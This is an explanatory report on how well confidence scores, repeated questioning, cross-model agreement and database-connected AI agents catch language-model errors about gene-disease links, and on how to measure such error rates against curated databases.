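Even a live database contains old judgements. ClinGen's variant panels aim to re-examine likely pathogenic and uncertain variants every two years, according to *The new frontier of newborn screening*, but eight years passed between ClinGen's reviews of the gene RANGRF. Disease names can also remain in use after the evidence changes. The vocabulary Mondo still includes "Brugada syndrome 7", which it defines by the gene SCN3B, although ClinGen has refuted the link between that gene and Brugada syndrome.

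## Whether confidence or agreement between models is a useful check

A user who doesn't have time to look up every claim can ask the model how confident it is, repeat the question, or ask a second model. Each method exposes some wrong answers but misses many of the errors that a model makes consistently or shares with other models.

### What a stated confidence is worth

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a model answers 200 questions about genes. It gives 120 of its answers a confidence of 95%, and 108 of them (90%) are right, so it is overconfident by 5 percentage points. It gives the other 80 a confidence of 70%, and 48 of them (60%) are right, a gap of 10 points. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers:

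(120 × 5 + 80 × 10) ÷ 200 = 7 percentage points

Good calibration alone does not help find errors. A model that is right 90% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 90% has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. To be useful for checking, the confidence also has to be lower when the answer is wrong. Researchers measure this with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

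In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six general models 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions each. After each answer, they showed the model the question and its answer again and asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100.

| Model | Right answers | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 6.0 |
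| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 6.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 9.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 9.4 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 12.7 |

Gemini 2.5 was second for accuracy but second to last for calibration, because it was overconfident. Calibration error also varied between medical specialties, from 4.1 points for questions about skin to 14.1 for social and preventive medicine. There is no separate figure for genetics.

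These averages don't show how many errors a low score would catch. *Performance of the Large Language Models*, a 2025 study of the Chinese nursing licence examination, gives the counts needed to work this out. Four systems answered 237 questions each and rated their own confidence, and the researchers treated a score of 8 or more as high. Only 28 of the 948 answers had a lower score, and 18 of those were wrong. A low score was therefore a good warning, but low scores flagged only 8% of the systems' 224 errors.

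Most users never ask a model for a numerical confidence rating and judge by its tone instead, which is no safer. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), about 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it used strong wording, but for two Llama models the strength of the wording made no significant difference to accuracy.

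Models are also more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), researchers presented answers as either the model's or the user's. For some wrong answers, the model's confidence was close to zero when the answer was presented as the user's but as high as 60% when it was presented as the model's. Asking "are you sure?" in the same conversation is therefore a weak test.

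A model's token probabilities are a somewhat better guide to whether its answer is correct than the confidence it states. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, a 2025 study, found this for every model it tested on 2,487 American medical examination questions, though the difference was tiny for GPT-4o. Chat products rarely show these probabilities, so the finding is mainly useful to people who build or test systems.

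### Whether specialised models are better judges of themselves

The evidence on specialised models is mixed, and none of it comes from questions about gene-disease links. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) provides the fairest comparison, between a medical version of Llama 3.1 and the general version. Both had to choose the right definition of a medical term and decide whether a term was specialist jargon. The medical version did slightly worse on definitions (74.1% against 76.1%) and clearly worse on jargon (53.1% against 58.8%). It was also more overconfident, especially when its confidence was highest. When only the medical version was wrong about jargon, it had almost always labelled an ordinary word as jargon.

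*Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports a calibration error of 44 points for a medical model that answers questions about images, compared with 28 for a general one. The medical model's AUROC was 0.49, so its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The two models have different origins, so medical training may not be the reason for the gap.

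Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fact or Guesswork?*, found the opposite on a task closer to checking a gene-disease link. The models judged whether single medical statements were true, such as a claim that a drug is unsafe for a given condition. The medical models Meditron and MeLLaMA were better calibrated than four small general models, though Meditron was still overconfident in the middle of its confidence range. Most of the general models were smaller than both medical ones, which may account for some of the difference. Buyers and developers should therefore ask for calibration figures on the kind of question they intend to use, because they can't assume that medical training improves calibration.

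### Asking the same question again

A model picks each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. The answers vary widely when no candidate has a high probability, but the model will repeat a wrong answer that has a high probability. A changed answer is therefore a clear sign that the model is unreliable on that question, while a repeated answer may reflect either knowledge or a consistent error.

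Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, compared several measures of confidence in ten open models, two of them biomedical, on 1,810 medical questions. The best was to ask each question ten times, with the answer options in a different order, and calculate the entropy of the answers:

entropy = −(p₁ × ln p₁ + p₂ × ln p₂ + …)

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the ten answers that chose each option. Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0, a seven-to-three split has 0.61, and an even split between two options has 0.69. A user can instead count how often the answer changes. The biomedical models were not consistently better than the general ones by this measure and were often overconfident. The measure worked even for the smallest model, which answered only about half of the obstetrics questions correctly but varied its answers more when it was wrong.

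Asking a model the same question repeatedly is much less informative when the model is consistently wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed data from 53 participants in a university course, who asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models hard science questions 50 times each. The table shows how often the most common answer was right, for all questions and for those where at least 80% of the 50 answers agreed.

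| Model | Right on all questions | Right when at least 80% agreed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 58% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 52% |

GPT-4.1, the largest of these models, repeated its answers most often, but its consistency was the least useful as a check on accuracy. Almost half of its consistent answers were wrong. The questions were deliberately difficult and the models are no longer new, so this error rate will not apply to routine questions about genes. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, a 2025 study, also found that agreement between repeated answers overstated the accuracy of leading models on clinical problems designed to be hard.

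A model can repeatedly give the same wrong answer. In *Performance and limitations of four large language models in genetic counseling*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked four models 1,080 textbook questions about thalassaemia, a group of inherited blood disorders, in five rounds several days apart. The hardest were the 240 "multiple-choice" questions, a category separate from single-choice and true-false. Grok 4.1 Fast gave the same answer to 81% of these in all five rounds, but its average accuracy was only 72%, or roughly 67 errors per round. Its answers changed on only 45 questions, so even if it got all of those wrong every time, it must have given the same wrong answer five times to at least 22 others. The researchers had turned off random sampling, which makes answers more repeatable than they would be in an ordinary chat.

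Asking the same question in another language is a stronger variation. Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik (2026), in *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, put 100 four-option questions to five models, once in English and once in Turkish. Their results imply 18 cases in which a model failed a question in at least one language. In 13 of these, the model answered correctly in the other language, so a user who asked in both would have seen a contradiction. In the other five, the model chose the same wrong option both times. Each version ran only once, so some of the changes may have been random, but a contradiction is a useful warning whatever its cause.

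### What a second model adds

A second model is a good check only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose two models are each wrong on 3% of questions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 3% × 3% = 0.09% of questions. If half of each model's errors are shared, both are wrong on 1.5%, almost 17 times as many. For 10,000 questions:

| Result | Independent errors | Half of errors shared |
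|---|---|---|
| Both right | 9,409 | 9,550 |
| One right, one wrong | 582 | 300 |
| Both wrong | 9 | 150 |

Suppose also that when both models get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer. If half of each model's errors are shared, the models agree on 9,700 questions and are wrong on 150 of them, so agreement cuts the error rate only from 3% to 1.5%. Disagreement is much more informative, because it raises the chance that the user's own model is wrong from 3% to 50%.

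Real models fall somewhere between complete independence and complete overlap. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for this:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The two error rates are p₁ and p₂, and r is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are independent. The half-shared example corresponds to an r of about 0.48. In tests of 15 open models on true-or-false claims, the correlation between the models' written answers averaged 0.25. If two models each had an error rate of 3%, that correlation would make both wrong on about 0.8% of questions, nine times the rate for independent errors.

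Choosing a model from another company helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues also read the models' judgements from their internal activity. By one such method, errors were less correlated in pairs from different model families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but both models still accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a public set of four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors coincided, even between models from different companies.

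### Two examinations in medical genetics

Gündoğdu Öğütlü and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4. Half of the 100 questions came from a published revision book, and the researchers wrote the other half for the study. The models got 97.7% of the 1,000 answers right, and their 23 errors were on 12 questions. Seven of those questions had one error each. On each of the other five, which had two or more errors, every model that erred chose the same wrong option.

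Two questions accounted for ten of the errors. One was which human chromosome is the smallest. Sequencing has shown that chromosome 21 contains less DNA than chromosome 22, but all five wrong answers were "22". Geneticists originally numbered the chromosomes roughly from largest to smallest, which suggests that answer. A genome database would show the error, but polling several models might not, because they might all give the old textbook answer.

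The other question was about Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an X-linked disease that causes muscle wasting. A woman's mother was certain to be a carrier, so the woman began with a 1 in 2 chance of being one herself. She then had three unaffected sons, which makes it less likely that she is a carrier. If she is one, the chance of three unaffected sons is ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8. If she isn't, it is practically 1. Bayes' theorem combines these figures:

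(½ × 1/8) ÷ (½ × 1/8 + ½ × 1) = 1/9, or about 11%

All five wrong answers gave the same probability. The correct answer depends on the family, so no gene database contains it, and the way to check it is to redo the calculation.

The finding that models "converged" on the same errors needs careful interpretation because the researchers counted each model twice, once per language. Two errors on a question can therefore come from one model, and the totals show that this must have happened on at least one of the three questions with two errors. The chromosome and Duchenne questions are stronger evidence of convergence because at least three different models failed each one. If three models picked among the three wrong options at random, they would all match only one time in nine, though some wrong options are more plausible than others.

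A month later, *Benchmarking the performance of large language models on medical genetics questions*, by Basdemirci and Tassoker, seemed to show the opposite. They gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3 a set of 233 questions from the Turkish specialty examination for doctors. The models got 97.9%, 96.6% and 96.1% right. A majority vote among the three would have scored 98.3%, and Basdemirci and Tassoker describe the models' errors as complementary.

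| Who was wrong | Questions |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 219 |
| Exactly one model | 10 |
| Exactly two models | 0 |
| All three models | 4 |

The majority vote corrected all ten errors that only one model made, but it beat GPT-5.1 alone by only one question, 229 to 228. All three models missed four questions, whereas fewer than 0.01 would be expected if their errors were independent. One of the four concerned the genes involved in pancreatic cancer, and another required calculating a protein's length from its DNA. These shared failures do not prove that the models learned the same false facts, because some questions are harder for any model and an error in the official answer key would look the same. Basdemirci and Tassoker also do not report whether the models chose the same wrong options.

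They interpret Cohen's kappa values of 0.45 to 0.61 between pairs of models as a sign that the models fail on different questions. But kappa is 0 when two models' errors overlap only as much as chance would predict, so these values show considerable overlap. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both wrong on four questions (1.7%), which is close to the half-shared example above.

The two studies are therefore compatible. In both, most of the questions that caused errors caused only one, or caused them in only one model, so a second model would usually expose the mistake. Both also had a few questions that several models got wrong. Gündoğdu Öğütlü and colleagues emphasise the shared errors, while Basdemirci and Tassoker emphasise the isolated ones. The studies recorded 23 and 22 errors, too few for either to give a reliable figure for how often two models share an error about genetics.

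Majority voting can also be less accurate than the best single model when the models differ more in quality. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time and often outvoted the ones that were right.

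### Which signals to act on

Low confidence, an answer that changes and disagreement between models all justify a closer look. They are most useful for deciding which links in a long list to check first. None of them shows which answer is right, so the user still needs the database record.

A fair comparison requires asking the second model the original question in a new conversation, without mentioning the first answer, because models tend to agree with their users. Comparing the two answers takes the same care over old gene symbols and inheritance patterns as comparing an answer with a database record.

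Agreement on an open question is stronger evidence than agreement on a multiple-choice one, because two models are very unlikely to pick the same wrong gene from thousands by chance. But they can easily do so if both learned from the same papers. For example, several models could link RANGRF to Brugada syndrome, with high confidence and in every repetition, because the early papers did. High confidence, a firm tone, repeated answers and agreement between models therefore never justify skipping the database lookup.

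For some questions, the subject is a better guide to the risk of error than anything in the model's behaviour. Zhong and colleagues also gave their four models the real test results of 150 couples and found 145 severe errors. Only three were in reading the test reports, while 116 were in estimating the risk to a child or predicting how ill the child would be. A couple who need such an estimate should get it from a genetic counsellor, even if every model they ask gives the same one.

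## Connecting a model to the databases

A connected model can search a database itself before the user sees an answer, but it can also query the wrong database, receive the wrong record or misread the right one. Users can catch these errors only if the system shows them the model's queries and the records it received.

### One question, from query to record

GeneGPT was one of the first such systems for genetics. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *GeneGPT*, built it on Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code. The prompt contains instructions, descriptions of the NCBI's query formats, a few worked examples and the user's question. For a question such as "What are the genes related to Currarino syndrome?", the process should run like this:

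1. The model writes a web address that searches the NCBI's version of OMIM for the disease, followed by an arrow.
2. The arrow tells an ordinary program to pause the model, open the address and paste the result into the text. The result is a list of identifiers.
3. The model continues from there and writes a second address, which requests summaries of those entries.
4. The program pastes in the summaries, and the model writes "Answer:" followed by the gene.
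5. A blank line ends the process, and the program gives the user the text after "Answer:".

The model only writes text, and it learns when to request a lookup mainly from the worked examples. When Jin and colleagues gave it only one of the format descriptions, it failed every task. With a single worked example of finding a gene's official symbol, it did about as well as with the full prompt on every task except matching DNA sequences.

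GeneGPT leaves the addresses and records out of its final answer, although the program has them. A system meant for checking should keep them. *CIViC MCP* (Schimmelpfennig, Cody and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for CIViC, a curated database of variants in cancer. A user might ask what the variant EZH2 Y646F means in follicular lymphoma, a blood cancer. The model picks out the variant and the disease and passes them to a search tool. The tool returns CIViC's evidence items, each with its own web address and a PubMed number, and the model links to them in its answer.

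### Querying before the answer

GeneGPT's model writes every query itself. According to Shang and colleagues, SeqSnap's model only sorts the question into a category, and the program uses that category to choose which NCBI service to call. DNA sequences go to BLAST, a tool that finds matching sequences, and questions about variants go to the NCBI's variant database. The model then summarises the result.

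Using set categories makes a system more predictable but limits what it can look up. SeqSnap scored zero on converting Ensembl codes into gene symbols, while GeneGPT, which uses the same NCBI services, got every such question right on an earlier version of the test. Both scores appear in a comparison in *GeneGenie* (Abdelsalam, El-Safty and colleagues, 2026). A user who knows only that a system is "connected to the NCBI" can't tell which questions it looks up there.

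GeneGenie, from August 2026, always follows the same five steps. A model plans the lookups, and keywords in the question determine which stored collections to search. The system then retrieves the closest documents from those collections, runs the planned tools, and has a model combine everything into an answer. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it got 72.4% of the GeneTuring questions exactly right, compared with 15.8% for the best model without tools.

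Results were much weaker for gene-disease links. GeneGenie scored 47% on that module, and SeqSnap scored 57% with partly correct answers also counted. Abdelsalam and colleagues blame imprecise retrieval and confusion between gene and protein names. A mismatch between databases may also have contributed, because the answer key comes from OMIM, while GeneGenie prioritises stored GenCC links.

That collection contains only links graded "definitive" or "strong", which keeps out weak claims but also omits warnings about them. For example, a search would not show that ClinGen has refuted the link between RANGRF and Brugada syndrome. A better design would store every grade and require the model to report it.

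### Retrieving stored records or training on them

A developer can also copy the databases in advance and search the copy. *Boosting GPT models for genomics analysis* (Lu and Cosgun, 2025), a project from Microsoft and Yale, did this with 190 million variant annotations drawn from four databases and a program that predicts a variant's effects. Each annotation became one line in a searchable index. When a user asks about a variant, the search service finds the matching lines and adds them to the prompt, and GPT-4o writes the answer.

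They compared this with fine-tuning, which means training the model further. For the main fine-tuning test, they trained GPT-4 on 3,000 ClinVar variants, each with 13 pieces of information such as its gene, position and associated condition. They then tested it on 100 of those variants.

| Set-up | Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | Name the gene for a random ClinVar variant | Under 2% |
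| GPT-4o alone | The same for variants in ten much-studied genes, given their positions | 68% |
| GPT-4o with retrieval | Give every stored field for 100 variants from each source | 100% |
| GPT-4 after fine-tuning | Give all 13 fields | About 20% |
| GPT-4 fine-tuned on one field | Gene | 95% |
| GPT-4 fine-tuned on one field | Condition | 54% |
| GPT-4 fine-tuned on one field | Catalogue number | 64% |

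The 54% for conditions overstates what the model learned, because it always answered "not provided", the most common entry in the training data. The results for catalogue numbers support the earlier explanation that models struggle with strings they split into fragments. When Lu and Cosgun replaced each number with a word that the model processes as a single token, accuracy rose from 64% to 99%.

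Retrieval was also far cheaper. The index took about 30 hours to build and cost about $250 a month in August 2024. Fine-tuning on 3,000 variants cost about $25, so 190 million annotations would cost roughly $1.6 million at the same rate. A developer can also attach the index to a newer model but would have to repeat the fine-tuning.

Retrieval is clearly the better method for adding facts. Lu and Cosgun think fine-tuning is still useful for teaching a model general patterns, and they suggest combining the two.

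However, the perfect score for retrieval came from a narrow test. The questions gave each variant's exact position, which suits a keyword search, and the model only had to report what the matching line contained. About 97% of the annotations came from gnomAD, a database of how common variants are, so most of them contain no information about disease. The model also failed to apply the rule that a common variant is unlikely to cause a rare disease. The ClinVar data dated from June 2024, so the index will return old classifications until someone rebuilds it.

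*LA-MARRVEL* tests a harder task, ranking the genes that might explain a patient's rare disease. Claude models working from the prompt alone put the causal gene first in about 12% to 15% of cases, compared with about 78% for the full system. The full system first narrows the candidates with a conventional program, then gives the model stored information about the genes, diseases and variants, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the shorter list from that of the added information.

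### Answering first and checking afterwards

GeneAgent (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), from the US National Institutes of Health, checks a model's answer after the model has produced it. It was built for gene-set analysis, which means working out what a group of genes does together. GPT-4 proposes a name for the shared process and explains each gene's role. The system then splits this answer into single claims, for example that ERBB2, KRAS and several other genes take part in a particular signalling pathway. It uses the gene symbols to query up to 18 databases and marks each claim "supported", "partially supported" or "refuted". Finally, GPT-4 uses these verdicts to revise its answer.

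The important step is bringing in outside evidence. NIH (2025) warns that a model checking its output against its own training can sound more confident and still be wrong.

Wang and colleagues tested GeneAgent on 1,106 gene sets with known functions, and the test produced 15,903 claims. To keep the test fair, they blocked any database that contained the answers for those sets.

| Outcome | Share of claims |
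|---|---|
| Supported | 84% |
| Partially supported | 1% |
| Refuted | 8% |
| No clear verdict | 7% |

Claims that lacked full support appeared in 794 of the gene sets, and GeneAgent revised 703 of those. On average, the final process names were only slightly closer to the correct ones than GPT-4's unchecked names. In the largest group of gene sets, the average similarity rose from 0.689 to 0.705, where 1 is a perfect match. The number of names scoring above 0.9 rose from 104 to 170.

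Two experts then reviewed the verdicts on 132 claims from ten randomly chosen gene sets and judged 122 of them (92%) correct. They compared each verdict with the evidence that GeneAgent had retrieved, so the 92% mainly measures how well the system interpreted that evidence and is a weaker guide to whether it retrieved the right evidence. Wang and colleagues attribute their poorest results largely to problems with retrieval. GeneAgent sometimes rejected a correct name because its databases covered too little, and sometimes approved a wrong one because it used an unsuitable database.

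The 92% figure also may not apply to gene-disease links, which the review did not test separately. A checker for such links would need a "not found" verdict, which GeneAgent lacks. Without one, it could label a real link "refuted" because no curator has recorded it yet.

A system can combine the approaches by retrieving records before it answers and then checking each sentence of its answer against them. The check is useful even when retrieval works well, because a model can add claims that none of the records contain.

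### What AI agents could query in 2026

An AI agent is a model that chooses and uses tools over several steps. Many connections between agents and databases now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard that the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) compares to a universal plug adapter. The database's operator or a third party runs a server that offers a list of named tools. The agent picks a tool and supplies a gene or disease, and the server's own code runs the query.

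DISGENET has had an official connector since 16 July 2026. One of its tools, "find_disease_genes", returns results with scores and links to the supporting sources. According to DISGENET, agents that write their own queries tend to invent addresses and use invalid identifiers. Anyone with an account can connect, but the limits of their plan probably apply, such as the free licence's restriction to curated data.

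Unofficial connectors can also supply the same data. Claude Marketplaces' *mcp-mydisease* describes a connector, not affiliated with the data's provider, that supplies DisGeNET links through another service, MyDisease.info. An answer that credits DisGeNET may therefore come from a copy, and the user should check which version the copy contains.

With a key, a program can use OMIM's own interface to request an entry by its number and choose which parts to receive, such as the text, the gene map or the clinical features, as OMIM's form shows. *Omim Tools*, from the Zitnik Lab at Harvard Medical School, lets an agent use this interface, but each user has to supply their own key. A program can also query OMIM through NCBI, but NCBI lists OMIM among the resources on its site that may be under copyright and still expects users to follow the owner's terms.

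For ClinVar and ClinGen, several groups offer connectors:

- OpenCRAVAT takes a variant and returns classifications from sources such as ClinVar and ClinGen, along with how common the variant is.
- TogoMCP, described in DBCLS's *MCP interface*, covers more than 20 databases, including ClinVar.
- A third-party connector listed in Glama's *gencc link* returns each expert group's grade for a gene-disease pair, with the inheritance pattern, PubMed numbers and any conflict between groups. GenCC includes ClinGen's grades, so this is the most useful of the three for checking a causal claim.

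A connector can make a small model competitive. MARRVEL-MCP gives models access to databases of variants, diseases, gene activity and animal studies. It raised the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b, a model that can run on a local computer, from 41% to 94%, according to Baylor College of Medicine's *Using the power of AI to make genetic diagnosis easier*. An earlier version of the study, *MARRVEL-MCP*, reported a rise from 33% to 95% on 45 questions written by experts. The tool's developers still considered 95% too low for diagnosis without human review.

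A connector's licence covers only its software. BioMCP, for instance, has a permissive open-source licence, but Glama's *Policies* notes that each database it connects to may have its own terms. The same page tells users not to send patient data to outside databases without explicit authorisation. Even a model running on a hospital's own computers can reveal a patient's details in the queries it sends to those databases.

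### Failures that remain

| Failure | How it shows | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong identifier or database in the query | An answer about something else, or no result | Show the query, with the official name beside each identifier |
| Empty result filled from memory | A claim with no record number | Label every claim that has no record |
| Wrong record | The record's gene or disease differs from the question's | Compare the names, numbers and inheritance pattern |
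| Correct record misreported | The answer and the record disagree | Print the record beside the claim |
| Text-mined link presented as established | "Causes", with no expert grade | Show the type of source and the validity class |
| Citation that doesn't support the sentence | A real paper with a different or weaker finding | Show the passage that supports the claim |

The best-measured rates for the first four come from Jin and colleagues, who classified all of GeneGPT's errors by hand. The table gives their counts for five tasks of 50 questions each.

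| Task | Wrong database, or none | Wrong search terms | Result misread | Answer not in the result | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genes for a disease | 15 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Location of a gene | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| Locations of a disease's genes | 4 | 7 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Function of the gene linked to a variant | 0 | 0 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| Other names of the gene containing a DNA sequence | 0 | 30 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

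Codex is an old model, so these rates are out of date, but they show how much the type of failure depends on the question. When asked about genes linked to a disease, Codex usually failed by querying the NCBI's gene database instead of OMIM, or by querying nothing. The counts appear to come from the shorter version of the prompt, which had no example of an OMIM search. With the longer version, which had one, Codex scored 0.76 on this task, compared with 0.66 with the shorter version.

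Wrong identifiers are less likely if the agent can't write its own queries. In early tests of the CIViC connector, Claude Sonnet 4 often wrote invalid or overly broad queries, so Schimmelpfennig and colleagues wrote the queries in advance and let the model fill in only the names. GPT-5's F1 score for reporting what CIViC contains about 100 combinations of variant, cancer and treatment was 94.2% with the connector and 49.4% without it.

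Fixed queries still depend on the right name. The CIViC connector replaces the user's wording with the closest name in its lists, and it measures closeness by counting shared pairs of neighbouring characters:

similarity = 2 × shared pairs ÷ total pairs in both names

"EZH2 Y646F" and "EZH2 Y646N" are different variants, but their names share eight of their nine pairs of adjacent characters, counting the space, which gives a similarity of 16 ÷ 18, or 0.89. If the variant the user asked about were missing from the list, the system could search for the other one instead. The answer should therefore show both the name the user typed and the name the system searched for.

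An empty result may be caused by a faulty query. According to Zitnik Lab's *Source code for tooluniverse.marrvel_tool*, the MARRVEL database reports success but returns an empty record if the gene symbol is in lower case. A search for "mnx1" would therefore make it look as if MARRVEL had nothing on MNX1. The tool avoids this by converting symbols to capitals. GeneGenie continues after a failed lookup, so the model may still write an answer from whatever other information it has.

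None of these studies measured how often a model fills such a gap from memory. A user can test for this with two questions. The first, about a well-established link such as PSEN1 and Alzheimer's disease, checks that the lookup works. The second is about an invented gene, such as OPA50. If the system describes OPA50 instead of reporting that it found no record, its other answers without a record number are suspect.

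A system that searches by similarity of meaning is at particular risk of retrieving **the wrong record**. By default, GeneGenie takes the three closest documents from each collection it searches, and these may not include one about the right disease. Software can catch some mismatches by comparing the gene symbol in the record with the one in the query, as the tool in Zitnik Lab's *Marrvel Tools* does. That tool also leaves out the OMIM number in MARRVEL's gene records because the developers found that the field contains an invalid placeholder. Since a correctly retrieved record can still contain a wrong identifier, it is worth opening the OMIM entry itself.

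**A misreported record** caused all 29 of GeneGPT's errors on the functions of genes linked to variants. The query had worked, but the model didn't extract the answer from the result. The best defence is to print the record beside the claim. The program should print it directly from the database's reply, because a model can change a record when retyping it. If a model wrote "PSEN1 causes acne inversa" and OMIM's line "?Acne inversa, familial, 3" appeared next to it, a reader could see that the model had dropped the question mark.

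A text-mined link can look established because the connector returns it in the same format as a curated one. A model writing fluent prose can easily leave out the link's score, such as DisGeNET's 0.10 for LEPR and pulmonary arterial hypertension. The developer can require the model to name the type of source for every link and to use "causes" only if an expert group has graded the link as at least "moderate". If grades conflict, the answer should give all of them. The GenCC connector reports the strongest grade along with any conflict, but a model that repeated only the strongest grade would hide the dispute.

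**A citation that doesn't support its sentence** is the hardest failure to detect automatically. A program can confirm that a PubMed number exists and that the paper mentions the gene, but both tests would pass even if the sentence said the gene causes a disease and the paper reported that it doesn't. A second model can compare the sentence with the cited passage, much as GeneAgent compares claims with database records. GeneAgent's verdicts were wrong or only partly right for about one claim in 13, so a person should read the passage when a decision about a patient depends on it.

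## Measuring a model's error rate against a database

Anyone who plans to ask a model thousands of questions, or to choose between two systems, needs to know how often the answers are wrong, which checking a single answer can't show. Measuring the error rate requires a set of questions, a reference database and a scoring rule, and changing any of these can affect the result as much as changing the model.

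### Which diseases to ask about

In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave language models the symptoms of real patients and asked for up to five possible diagnoses. They grouped the cases by how common each disease is. Llama-3.1-8B ranked the right disease first in 39.2% of cases where the disease affects at least one person in 100,000, but in only 4.6% of cases where it is rarer. No other small model in the main comparison did better on the rarer group. Llama would score about 36% on a test where 90% of cases came from the more common group, and about 8% on a test where only 10% did. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a far larger model, still had a wide gap between the two groups (49.5% against 22.4%).

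A tester should draw a fixed number of diseases from each group and report each group separately. An overall figure is useful only if it weights the groups as they occur in users' real questions. Repeated diseases can also distort the result. Jiang and colleagues used a collection with 10,374 patients but only 780 diagnoses. When the researchers counted every case equally, some models did more than 20 times better on the less rare diseases, but the gap shrank to between two and six times when the researchers counted every disease equally.

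The amount of research on a gene also affects the error rate. Huang and colleagues found that models were much more accurate on ordinary genes than on provisional ones, which have symbols starting with "LOC" and appear in few papers. A sample made up of genes the tester has heard of will therefore overstate every model's accuracy.

A good sample also includes questions for which naming a gene is the wrong response.

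| Group | Good answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Less rare diseases with a definitive link | The recorded gene or genes | Basic knowledge |
| Ultra-rare diseases with a definitive or strong link | The recorded gene or genes | Whether the model falls back on famous genes |
| Links published after the training cut-off | "I don't know", or the gene if the model can look it up | Guessing |
| Links that experts have disputed or refuted | A statement that the evidence is doubtful | Outdated claims |
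| Diseases with no known causal gene | "No known gene" | Invented links |

### When the model has already seen the answers

The test of GP-GPT used the model's own training data, on which a model can score well by repeating what it memorised. Published examination questions carry the same risk, but new questions, such as those Gündoğdu Öğütlü and colleagues wrote, avoid it.

A developer can hold out part of the database before training. They have to remove whole diseases, under all their names, from every source, rather than just individual sentences, because the same link may appear in an OMIM summary, a DisGeNET passage and a UniProt record. They also have to remove both forms of the question, since a model that has learned which disease a gene causes may be able to answer which gene causes the disease.

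Someone testing a finished model can use links that researchers published after its training cut-off. A year or two of new OMIM entries is enough for a modest test. Each link should be dated by its first paper or preprint, because it can be public for months before curators record it. Web search should be off unless the tester wants to measure the whole system, including search.

A lower score on new links may mean that memorisation inflated the score on old ones, but the new links may also be harder, because they often involve rarer diseases and less-studied genes. A second model with a later cut-off can help separate the two explanations. Suppose the first model gets 70% of the old links and 30% of the new ones, while the second, which could have learned both sets, gets 70% and 50%. About 20 points of the first model's drop would then come from harder questions, and the other 20 from its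 lack of exposure to the answers. This estimate is rough because the models differ in other ways.

### How to word the questions

Users rarely supply a list of possible answers, so a realistic test uses open questions. Scores from other formats can look much better. *An agentic AI framework connecting language models to electronic health records*, from September 2026, reports how two recent models did on gene-disease pairs without tools.

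| Format | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Score without any knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 311 true-or-false statements | 93.2% | 90.0% | 63.3%, by always giving the commoner answer |
| 306 questions with five options | 80.7% | 75.2% | About 20%, by guessing |

Access to a biomedical database raised scores on the five-option questions to 87.6% and 90.2% but made no significant difference to scores on the true-or-false statements. A test that used only true-or-false statements would have missed the improvement.

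The wording of the test questions should also come from the people who will use the model. In the best-known demonstration, now mainly of historical interest, Flaharty, Hu and colleagues (2024) asked models to identify 63 genetic conditions from short lists of symptoms (*Evaluating large language models on medical, lay-language, and self-reported descriptions*). GPT-4 got 89% to 90% right when the questions used textbook language. When they replaced the medical terms with everyday ones, such as "a big head" for "macrocephaly", accuracy changed significantly for 3 of the 11 models.

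The models did far worse on descriptions that patients had written themselves. NHGRI's *Leading AI models struggle to identify genetic conditions from patient-written descriptions* reports that the best model identified 21% of the conditions and some identified as little as 1%. This was partly because these patients often had extremely rare diseases. The patients' phrasing was also a problem, since accuracy improved when the researchers rewrote the questions about the same diseases in a standard format. Newer models may handle such phrasing better, but checking this requires a test that includes descriptions in patients' own words.

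### Matching names at scale

A person checking a single answer can convert old gene symbols and disease names by hand. A test with thousands of answers needs software to do this, and the software's mistakes become part of the model's measured error rate.

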